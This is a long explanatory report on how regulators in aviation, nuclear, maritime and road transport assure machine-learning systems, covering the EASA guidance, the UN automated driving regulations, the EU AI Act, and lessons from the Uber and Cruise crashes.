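1. The engineers define the conditions for its use and derive requirements for the data, such as the share of images that show wet runways at night.
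2. They collect and check the images, keeping the training and test sets separate.
3. They train the model and test whether it meets its requirements.
4. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again.
5. They check independently that the data and the learning process were adequate.

The second round of tests matters because the aircraft's computer is much smaller than the ones used in training. To fit on the smaller computer, the model may have to store its numbers less precisely, which can change its output when the runway is faint or distant.

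Besides evidence from learning assurance, EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, looks for explanations that suit the user, a realistic role for people, and monitoring after deployment. It warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. For example, a company may not need to qualify an AI tool that checks maintenance records if someone independently verifies all of its output.

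The second issue of the concept paper refined the guidance for AI that assists people (Level 1) and added guidance for AI that works with people under their oversight (Level 2). A detector that highlights the runway for the pilot would be Level 1. A draft third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August, adds guidance for reinforcement learning and for Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent.

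EASA has also started to turn the guidance into regulatory material. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications that cover Levels 1 and 2 and supervised and unsupervised learning, as Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports. It planned a second proposal in 2026 that would apply the specifications to particular parts of aviation.

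*Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, a special condition from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, draws on EASA's framework. A special condition lets an authority add requirements for an unusual design without rewriting the general rules. This one finds that the existing certification specifications for small aeroplanes do not deal adequately with machine learning.

Developers still need methods that meet these objectives. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement describes a two-year project called MLEAP, in which Airbus Protect and two partners looked for concrete means of compliance. They studied the questions that the port firm faced with its 3,000 recordings, including how to judge whether data are complete and representative.

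### Robots in hazardous environments

Nuclear operators have a strong reason to use autonomous machines, because a robot can enter places where radiation would harm a person. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, gives priority to automating harmful tasks even when this costs more.

The white paper, like the British working group's guidance, is an addition to existing standards. Its seven recommendations include defining the robot's tasks clearly, tracing each requirement through to the finished machine, concentrating the strongest checks on the parts where failure would matter most, and combining three kinds of evidence. For the nuclear robot, engineers might prove mathematically that its planning software never chooses a route through a forbidden area. They could then use simulations to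 check that it turns in time and physical tests to check whether its wheels slip on a wet floor. The proof covers every case in a simplified model, while the physical tests use the real robot but cover very few cases.

Mathematical proof works much better for a planner with written rules than for a learned detector. The white paper therefore recommends that a machine-learning classifier never control the robot's movements directly. A simpler component, which it calls a "governor", should check the classifier's output first. A governor could limit the robot to walking pace or stop it when a laser scanner detects an object. It needs its own source of information because it could not tell from the detector's output alone that the detector had missed someone.

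The white paper also calls for hazard assessments to include ethical risks, even those that do not affect safety, such as the use of a robot's cameras to monitor staff. The British working group excluded such risks, while EASA considers fairness and public confidence. These industries do not agree even on general questions about what an assurance process should cover.

### The Adelard study for the nuclear regulator

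Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects operators to justify computer-based safety systems in two ways. The first is production excellence, which means showing that the developers followed good practice throughout. The second is independent confidence-building measures, in which people other than the developers thoroughly assess the finished system. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for ONR, examines whether AI can meet either requirement.

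Production excellence is difficult to show because there is little settled practice to follow, and any practice defined now may soon be out of date. Good practice is also less useful for a learned component, because reviewers cannot check a trained model against its designers' intentions as they can check code.

The independent assessors would also have difficulty checking the nuclear robot's detector. They could use automated analysis to prove that the program running it will not crash, but they could often check its answers only by feeding in images and looking at the results. A small change in an image can produce an unexpected answer, so good results on two similar images do not guarantee a good result on one between them. Adelard concludes that testing alone is very unlikely to provide enough confidence.

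Adelard assesses the whole system around the AI, including automatic monitors and the people who supervise it. The detector's failures are systematic in principle, since the same image gives the same answer, but Adelard considers it more practical to treat them as random. Engineers can then design the rest of the system to tolerate a certain number of them. This works only if the people and monitors can catch the failures. Adelard warns that companies often add a human supervisor as a "liability sink", someone to blame for errors they had little chance of noticing.

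Another option is to adjust the AI so that its mistakes are safer. Adelard's example is a facial recognition system that denies entry when it is unsure. This is sensible at the entrance to a nuclear store but would be dangerous if the same system controlled the exit during a fire.

The study advises ONR but does not commit the regulator to accepting anything. It recommends a survey of how the industry wants to use AI and more research on what counts as an AI failure. Meanwhile, a site operator would have to make its own case for the robot, with the detector in as minor a role as possible.

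### Comparing the three industries

| | Ships | Aircraft | British nuclear sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The flag state or an organisation it recognises | The aviation authority | The operator and independent assessors, under ONR's oversight |
| How much risk is acceptable | What people expect of a conventional ship | No more than in aviation today, with machine learning limited to level C in the draft standard | As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) |
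| Learning in service | No specific ban in the software principles | Outside the scope of the draft standard | Probably infeasible to justify, according to Adelard |
| After an update | A new survey if the modification is major | Change control and renewed evidence | Repeat all the tests after any retraining, according to Adelard |
| General guidance used | IEC 61508 and STPA, as references | Little, since aviation has its own standards | ALARP, with general and automotive AI standards reviewed for ONR |

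If the detector company retrains the ship version to recognise wooden boats, the new model may become worse at recognising inflatable ones. Adelard would therefore have the company repeat every test. The IMO code's examples of major modifications include updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of software. The retrained detector could be compatible, secure and stable and still miss more inflatable boats than before. The code separately requires the owner to re-evaluate the description of operations after software changes, but the authority may decide how much of the risk assessment to repeat.

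Approvals may not carry over even within an industry. If an owner transfers a ship to another flag, its certificate is invalid until the new authority is fully satisfied that the ship meets the code.

### The case for shared guidance

Much of the company's work is the same for all four versions of its detector. It has to check the labels on its images, keep test images separate, look for rare cases and detect changes in service. If each authority specifies this work differently, the company has to document it several times with no gain in safety. Adelard similarly notes that several of the open research questions concern the whole AI industry, not only the nuclear sector.

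Shared guidance would also help authorities with few specialists. During the IMO negotiations, delegations pointed out that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee autonomous ships. Such a country is unlikely to have separate machine-learning experts for each of its ports, aircraft and railways.

Separate guidance is most justified where the surroundings determine what is safe. The port truck can usually stop when its detector fails. A ship may be able to hold its position, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. The nuclear robot can stop, but if it does so in a highly radioactive area, someone may have to go in to retrieve it. Given only a general instruction to "enter a safe state", designers would still have to work out what that state is, which is the hardest part of each design.

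The same term can also have different meanings. For the port truck, the operational design domain describes outside conditions such as lighting and weather, but in the IMO code it also includes internal events such as component failure. A supplier that reused the truck's description for the ship could therefore leave out all the internal failures without realising it.

EASA told the Asian and Pacific authorities that common questions, terminology and expectations about evidence might be more useful than copying one regulatory model unchanged. This seems right for the learned component, where an objective such as having representative data applies equally to boats and runways. But the acceptable miss rate and the response to a failure depend on the vehicle and its surroundings, so each industry has to decide those for itself.

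The three industries have borrowed mainly from established standards and from each other. The IMO code's references on risk and software include IEC 61508 but not SCSC-153 or the University of York's AMLAS and SACE. Adelard's appendix for ONR summarises seven documents. It also leaves out those three, but it includes ISO/PAS 8800, the international guidance on AI in road vehicles.

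## How guidance entered the law, 2024 to 2026

Governments have begun to turn this kind of guidance into law for road vehicles. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body that writes international vehicle rules, adopted two regulations on automated driving systems. Both require manufacturers to write a safety case and to run a safety management system, the standing arrangements by which an organisation finds, controls and monitors its risks.

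The regulations grew out of UN safety guidelines. A July 2024 table on GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, shows experts converting the guidelines line by line into draft legal requirements. The World Forum formally endorsed the guidelines only that November, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. At the June 2026 session, the World Forum also amended about 90 existing regulations so that they make sense for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

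Both regulations cover vehicles that do all the driving within their operational design domain, which means Level 3 and above. A truck that never leaves a port does not normally need this kind of approval, so the port firm still has to satisfy HSE.

### What a manufacturer has to show

If a company sought approval for a driverless taxi, the authority would audit its safety management system, which must cover the taxi from development until it leaves service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm's analysis of the January draft, notes that the company must also arrange periodic internal and external audits. An auditor might ask who can order the fleet off the road, or how near-miss reports reach the engineers.

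The safety case must show that the taxi is free from unreasonable risk. It must also describe the operational design domain, including the lighting, so the company has to decide whether the domain includes dusk and, if it does, make a claim about dusk in the safety case. Someone independent must review the safety case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the main American car industry lobby, complained to the US road safety regulator that the draft did not specify whether the reviewer could work for the manufacturer.

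The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and real roads. Simulation is the only practical way to run thousands of rare situations, but its results are unreliable if the simulator is unrealistic. The regulations therefore include credibility requirements. The company must show that it understands what its simulator can and cannot reproduce, and the authority assesses whether the simulator is suitable for the claims it is used to support.

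Here is how that might work for the taxi, with invented figures. At 70 km/h, with half a second to respond and braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 41 metres to stop. The simulator predicts that the detector will recognise a pedestrian at dusk from 45 metres, which is far enough. The engineers then repeat some of the simulated runs on a track, where the real detector recognises the pedestrian only from 38 metres. The simulator may still be accurate in daylight, but the company can't use it for claims about dusk until someone finds the cause of the difference.

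The authority can also run its own confirmatory tests. Draft guidance on the regulations lets it choose scenarios inside the operational design domain, at its edge or beyond it, and run them in a simulator if the simulator can handle them. An assessor who had read the safety case would probably choose scenarios set at dusk.

### Reporting after approval

Once the taxis are in service, the company must monitor them, investigate safety problems and report the significant ones. Each vehicle carries a data recorder for this purpose. The draft required a report for, among other things, an injury that needs medical attention or damage that requires a tow. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that this would include an injury treated with a bandage from a pharmacy, and a slight knock to a sensor that leaves a car undrivable. The first example is fair, but the second is weaker, since a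 regulator might well want to know how often slight knocks strand driverless taxis.

Crashes are rare, so regulators also want to use leading indicators, as UL 4600 does. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a test of two such indicators that the European Commission presented in October 2026. Researchers took 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary drivers, and checked how well simple measures separated crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832, and guessing would score 0.5.

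This would be less useful in practice than it sounds. A measure this good might catch 80% of crashes while also flagging 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, the regulator would receive about 20,000 false warnings for each crash. The regulator could still use the indicator to compare how closely different fleets follow other cars, which is probably its best use. The data also come from human drivers, and an automated car may crash for reasons unrelated to following too closely.

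### Why there are so few pass marks

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March 2026 that the regulations rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces the session report. Later changes to the binding regulation were largely editorial, though some affected the requirements for fallback and data recording.

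A fixed test works well for brakes because a few stops from a set speed represent most of what brakes have to do. Driving is much more varied. Five kinds of weather, four of lighting, six types of road and ten things a pedestrian might do already make 1,200 combinations. If an authority published 20 of them as the official test, manufacturers would make sure their vehicles passed those 20, and the results would be little evidence of how the vehicles handle the other 1,180.

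The drafters also had no agreed numbers to use. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has acknowledged that the data, methods and metrics for such performance standards "do not yet exist", as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. The drafters probably had a diplomatic reason as well. European authorities approve a vehicle before it goes on sale, while American manufacturers certify their own, and Sidley observes that the safety case approach lets each country fit the rules into its own system.

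The regulations set qualitative requirements for driving. The car must detect and respond to whatever is relevant to the driving task, obey traffic rules, and reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. Its driving "shall not cause a collision". Overall, it must perform "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver".

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adoption but objected to both quoted requirements. It argued that an absolute ban on causing collisions makes no allowance for blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the physics of stopping. It also argued that nobody has defined a competent and careful driver precisely enough to measure a car against one.

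The choice of driver greatly affects how much testing a company has to do. If sober, attentive drivers cause half as many deaths per kilometre as drivers overall, then by the formula for road tests a company has to drive twice as far without a death to show that its car matches them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation prefers the regulation's other general standard, the absence of unreasonable risk. That standard is no easier to measure, but it might suit manufacturers better because it doesn't require comparing the car with a driver.

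### The interpretation document

The UN experts have drafted a guidance and interpretation document to help people apply such phrases consistently. It explains terms and gives examples of evidence, but creates no new obligations. The European Commission had already published a similar interpretation of its own 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, with appendices of examples. CCAM's *Interpretation of EU Regulation on the Type Approval of Automated Driving Systems* describes that interpretation.

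GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed wording on the concept of a competent and careful driver. Under this wording, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept. They may combine several approaches, and "no single approach is presumed better". One company could therefore use national accident statistics and another a computer model of an attentive driver, and an authority could not reject either merely because it preferred the other.

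Other proposals from the spring of 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs lists, are more practical:

- When the taxi company tests how passengers use the controls, its volunteers should resemble the people who will ride in the taxi. It can't use only its own engineers.
- If the taxi is involved in a collision during testing, the company must analyse the root cause. If the automated system contributed, the company must show what it changed before approval.
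- Test coverage can be judged by operating environment, driving skills, type of scenario and traffic rules, with a footnote warning that none of these is enough alone.

The experts were less willing to discuss quantities. One requirement calls for sufficient tests of how a car falls back to a safe state when its user does not take over. In its proposed explanation of "sufficient", the European Commission asked manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they chose, and removed earlier references to numbers of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. The British working group had similar trouble defining "appropriate".

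The document is also late. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) records that some countries wanted it finished early, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations. The World Forum was due to consider it in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027, by which time the regulation it interprets may already be in force.

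### A binding regulation and a template

The World Forum needed two regulations because its members belong to two different treaties. The regulations have largely the same technical content but different legal effects.

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Typical users | The EU, Japan and South Korea | The United States, China and Canada |
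| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which also recognise one another's approvals | A template that each country may put into its own law |
| Who assesses the safety case | A type approval authority | Whoever the country designates |
| Position in late 2026 | Not yet in force | Established, but with no effect until a country acts |

In a formal notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) still called Regulation No. 185 a draft and gave countries six months to object. Objections from more than one-fifth of the parties to the treaty would block it. Otherwise it will enter into force in late January 2027, except in countries that object or choose not to apply it yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, which was wrong for this regulation.

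Mutual recognition is the main attraction for manufacturers. If the German authority approves the taxi under Regulation No. 185, Japan should accept that approval without reassessing the safety case. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring the regulation into its own approval system soon after adoption (*UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets EU approval procedures for fully automated vehicles.

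The template requires less of governments. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says each country should start a process to adopt some or all of it, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that China was already preparing a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions of its own.

Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. American vehicle safety standards must by law be objective, and manufacturers must be able to test their own cars against them. Nobody can test a car against "competent and careful". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation suggested putting the safety case into a different kind of federal rule that covers documents and reporting. NHTSA has so far chosen a milder option. In July 2026 it began updating its voluntary guidance on automated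 driving, which may gain chapters on safety cases and safety management systems, and it is taking comments until July 2027. American developers may therefore prepare the same documents as their European competitors in order to sell abroad, rather than to comply with American law.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain chose a very similar benchmark two years earlier. The Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, after a long review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. It lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can safely and legally travel autonomously. The Act also makes a company, rather than the person in the driving seat, responsible for how the vehicle drives.

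The Act leaves the meaning of "safely" to a Statement of Safety Principles, which the Secretary of State must write. Ministers must frame the principles with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain will be safer with these vehicles than without them.

A fleet could achieve the first aim but not the second. If driverless taxis drove as well as careful people but took most of their passengers from buses, there would be far more vehicles on the road, and total injuries could rise. The second aim also depends on how many companies receive authorisation, so any one manufacturer would find it hard to address in a safety case.

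A standard that compares a vehicle with a careful driver does not by itself require a company to fit an affordable extra sensor once the vehicle meets that standard, whereas ALARP does.

The Department for Transport collected evidence on the Statement between June and September 2025, including how to interpret the "careful and competent driver" standard. Ministers must then consult on the principles and put them before Parliament. The department planned to have the whole Act in operation in the second half of 2027. Until the Statement is final, companies know their vehicles must match a careful and competent driver, but not how officials will assess whether they do.

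Consultants did some of the technical preparation. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) divided regulation into phases. Engineers gather evidence before applying. An authority then approves the type of vehicle, and separately approves its deployment in a particular place. After that, data from service test the assumptions in the safety case. Approving deployment separately is sensible because the same taxi, running the same software, might be acceptable in a city centre with good street lighting and unacceptable on an unlit rural road.

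### The presumption of conformity

European product law has a more systematic way to give a technical document legal weight. The law contains only broad requirements, for example that a machine must not endanger people nearby. The European Commission then asks the European standards bodies, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard with the details. If the Commission is satisfied with the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

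From then on, authorities must presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity, and a standard that carries it is called a harmonised standard. A manufacturer may use another method but must then prove that the method is good enough. An Approved Code of Practice has a similar effect in Britain.

The presumption applies only to what the standard covers. If a harmonised standard for driverless yard trucks covered braking but not the detection of people, a truck that met it would have no presumption on detection. An authority can also rebut the presumption by showing that the product is dangerous. A manufacturer that follows ISO/PAS 8800 or UL 4600 may have excellent evidence, but it has no presumption unless the European bodies adopt the text and the Commission cites it.

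### Which autonomous systems the AI Act reaches

The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies on this mechanism. Its strictest technical requirements apply to "high-risk" systems and cover areas such as data, accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards.

Cars, aircraft, ships' equipment and trains already have their own approval laws. For these, the AI Act mostly just instructs the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it next writes detailed rules under those laws. A driverless taxi in Paris therefore has to satisfy vehicle approval law, and the AI Act's requirements would apply to it only through rules made under that law.

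The 2024 Act directly covers a group of products that includes machinery, lifts and medical devices. An AI system in this group is high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and product law requires an outside body to assess that product. The imaging system that the British working group invented would very probably be high-risk. The Act also lists uses that are high-risk whatever the product, including safety components used to manage road traffic and supplies of water, gas and electricity.

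The port truck would be a borderline case if its manufacturer sold it in the EU. A vehicle built for yard work is likely to count as machinery. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. The truck's detector uses machine learning and protects people, but it stops learning before release, so lawyers could argue either way about whether its behaviour evolves. Lawmakers have also discussed taking machinery out of the group that the AI Act covers directly, because the two laws overlap.

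### Late standards and new deadlines

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards to support the AI Act by 30 April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the first of the main drafts, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025. That month the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work and aimed to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026, some 20 months late.

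This mattered because the Act's deadlines were fixed. The requirements for the listed high-risk uses were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. Manufacturers would have had to comply without a harmonised standard, and so without the presumption of conformity.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's requirements for both the listed uses and AI in products. Under its proposal, the requirements would apply once standards or other support became available, or by final dates if they never did. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states preferred certainty, and in May 2026 they provisionally agreed on fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. These are the dates to plan for, but manufacturers should check them against the amendment published in the Official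 Journal, because a provisional agreement does not change the law. The postponement does not affect the Act's original bans on certain practices, in force since February 2025, or its duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025.

A fixed date reduces uncertainty for manufacturers, but if the committees deliver the standards late again, firms will face the same problem in 2027. The postponement also means that the people the requirements were meant to protect will wait at least a year longer for that protection.

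### The case that regulators can judge a safety case

All of this depends on competent people reading what the manufacturers write. There is some reason for confidence, since British regulators have assessed safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms for decades. In a case closer to the present subject, Germany's vehicle authority approved a Level 3 driving system from Mercedes-Benz in December 2021 under an earlier UN regulation, No. 157, which also called for an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. However, that system worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, which is a much simpler task than driving a taxi through a city.

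A regulator can choose a few important claims and trace each one to its evidence without repeating the manufacturer's engineering. An assessor who asked for the port detector's results by time of day would learn within an afternoon that few of the recordings showed dusk. If the answers are poor, the regulator can demand more tests or refuse approval.

Regulators could also use data from systems in service to check whether a manufacturer's safety claims are valid. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary from the British transport research company TRL, describes work to specify a dataset for this purpose. Such checks make the first assessment less critical, provided that the authority is willing to withdraw an approval.

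Mutual recognition could also save effort, because one thorough assessment would serve dozens of countries. British officials have suggested going further and approving an automated driving system as a separate unit, so that a supplier selling the same system to five carmakers would not need five full assessments. They noted risks, including that a supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility might become unclear.

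### Shortages of staff and access

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation disagrees. It told NHTSA that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft requires, and that the draft sets no time limit for a decision and provides no route of appeal. The claim about capacity is too sweeping as it stands. The lobby group gave no staffing figures for any country, and its members would benefit from lighter checks.

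Less biased evidence supports the same conclusion, though. HORIBA MIRA, which was helping to design an approval system rather than opposing one, recommended that the regulator receive a summary report because the full safety cases "may be impractical to scrutinise". The summary would contain all the information the regulator needs. But the manufacturer and operator would decide what went into it, and summaries tend to leave out details like the shortage of recordings at dusk.

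Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator has too few people. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a few dozen staff to oversee roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work on its behalf. FAA engineers did not fully understand the MCAS software they were approving. Aviation regulators have far more experience with software than most road vehicle authorities.

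Mutual recognition makes the weakest authority more important. A Swiss delegate asked whether the binding regulation's competence requirements would also apply to authorities that merely receive an approval from abroad, and the British delegate replied that they would apply only to those that grant one. This is practical, since a small country could hardly employ a full team of specialists. But it may leave the receiving country unable to tell a thorough assessment from a superficial one, while a manufacturer may be able to choose where it seeks approval.

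An authority needs clear instructions as well as enough staff. In September 2026, three months after the vote, British officials reviewed Regulation No. 185 and found requirements with no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. They asked whether to align that part of the text, simplify it or remove it. A Japanese paper the following month discussed the problem of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does all the driving. Such a car has no separate detector to assess, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash.

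Regulators also need access to companies' safety information, a problem that more staff would not solve. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California's vehicle regulator suspended the company's permits and accused it of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise disputed this at the time, but later admitted giving federal regulators a false report. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false safety information. The UN regulations require a recorder in each vehicle, which helps only if the authority can obtain and interpret the data.

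Manufacturers have their own reasons to limit access. A safety case reveals years of design work, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation fears that competitors could learn from it through a shared assessor, or that lawyers could use a company's frank internal analysis against it in court. Confidentiality agreements could address the first concern. The second is harder to address because a company that expects its doubts to be quoted in a lawsuit has a reason not to write them down, which leaves the assessor with less information.

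The UN experts started a series of workshops on these practical questions in October 2026. They plan at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. By then the first approvals under Regulation No. 185 could be almost two years old.

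## Whether following the guidance makes systems safer

An authority that applies the new UN regulations can check whether a manufacturer has a safety management system and a reviewed safety case. It is much harder to tell whether having them prevents injuries. A firm in the port might meet all 44 of the British working group's objectives and still have a vehicle run over a worker in a situation nobody had considered, while a firm that ignored the guidance might hurt nobody because a good fence keeps people away from its vehicles.

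Neither the projects that used the British objectives nor the early trial of AMLAS reported a comparison with similar systems developed without the guidance. The other evidence is less direct and comes from crash investigations, one large fleet's accident record and research on older software standards.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

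The car was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) when it detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before the impact and about 107 metres away. It could have stopped in about 44 metres, assuming half a second to respond and braking at 6 metres per second squared. But the software classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist, and it never predicted her path correctly. It made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it ignored an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it.

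The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if braking could reduce the severity of a crash but not prevent it, and relied on the operator in the driving seat instead. By a rough calculation, immediate braking at 6 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph.

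The operator was looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show. Uber had banned phones at the wheel, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the ban. However, managers rarely checked the in-car camera recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Uber had also removed the second operator from each car the previous autumn, which let it run more cars. It disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

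The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

Most of these failings had little to do with machine learning, and guidance covering only learned components would not have corrected them. The federal guidance of the time was voluntary and gave developers no way to assess their own safety processes. Uber did not publish a self-assessment under it until November 2018. The crash is therefore good evidence that neglecting basic safety management is dangerous, but it provides little evidence of how well a company would have done by following the guidance.

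Uber made many changes before it resumed testing on public roads that December. It put two people in each car, monitored the driver's attention while the car was moving, and limited speed to 25 mph. It left Volvo's emergency braking on and let its own software brake even when a crash was unavoidable. It set up a separate safety department and began work on a safety management system, which it expected to take four or five years. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. This result is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which situation the software had to handle.

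Changes to guidance and oversight were less uniform. Discussions of UL 4600 began a month after the crash, and Uber published its safety case framework in 2019. Uber promised to release more safety information in 2020 (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). The NTSB recommended that federal regulators make self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them, and that Arizona have experts review each application to test. At the time of the NTSB's report, Arizona still had no such process. Its committee on self-driving vehicles had met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

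### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and dragged her. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the car until it hit her.

The taxi's software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the taxi pulled over instead of making an emergency stop and dragged her about 6 metres. A mapping error contributed, because the software did not detect that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. Cruise published these findings in January 2024.

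Pulling over is the wrong response when a person is under the car, although it is sensible after many minor collisions because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. Testing the pedestrian detector would not have revealed this problem, however well the detector worked. Engineers following a process such as SACE, which requires them to analyse the system's decisions in each operating scenario, could have found it, but only if somebody had thought of a person trapped under the car.

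Cruise also hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine how it had dealt with regulators. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors. They found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let officials ask questions. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The lawyers found no proof that Cruise intended to deceive anyone, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

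The lawyers did not assess whether Cruise's vehicles or safety processes were adequate, as Luu points out in notes on their report. Their findings and Exponent's analysis explain the technical failure and the failure to inform regulators, but do not show whether Cruise followed good practice when it designed the pullover manoeuvre.

By January 2024, Cruise had stopped all its driving, recalled and updated its software, and created a chief safety officer role. The chief executive and several other senior managers had left. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) gives a similar account of the crash and the lawyers' findings. Reporting duties such as those in the UN regulations address the failure to inform regulators, but they depend on companies understanding that they must volunteer the important facts.

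Investigations like these identify particular weaknesses very well, but they cannot measure how much a practice reduces harm, because investigators seldom study companies that had the same weaknesses but no crash.

### The 275-million-mile calculation

Accident statistics are a more direct way to judge a fleet. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads.

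They used a version of the formula for road tests. If *F* is the highest acceptable chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, the number of failure-free miles needed for 95% confidence is:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*)

With *F* = 0.0000000109, this gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the shortest distance that would be enough, because it assumes that nobody dies. With one fatal failure, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. To estimate the rate to within 20%, rather than just show that it is below a limit, testers would need data covering about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths. At a lower confidence level of 50%, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, 64 million miles without a death would be enough.

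Kalra and Paddock argued that developers could not demonstrate safety before release by test driving alone. The website Driverless Future objects that their calculation should use fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. It cites 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes. Correcting for that ratio raises the required test distance to about 300 million miles, which does not alter the conclusion.

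### What a software change does to the evidence

The formula also applies only if the car stays the same. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, but the company releases ten versions of the software along the way and each drives a tenth of the distance. The latest version has driven only 27.5 million miles. Those miles alone show only that its rate is below about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit ten times the target.

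The company can count the earlier miles only if it has reason to think they are relevant to the new version. Establishing that might be easy after a change to the passenger display. It is much harder after engineers retrain the detector, because the new model can lose an ability the old one had.

The British working group took a stricter view in its 2017 paper. Alexander and colleagues argued that mileage evidence is "unstructured", meaning that nobody can divide it up or relate it to particular parts of the design, so any change to the system invalidates all of that evidence. They also objected that most miles are "boring" and contain few of the emergencies that matter.

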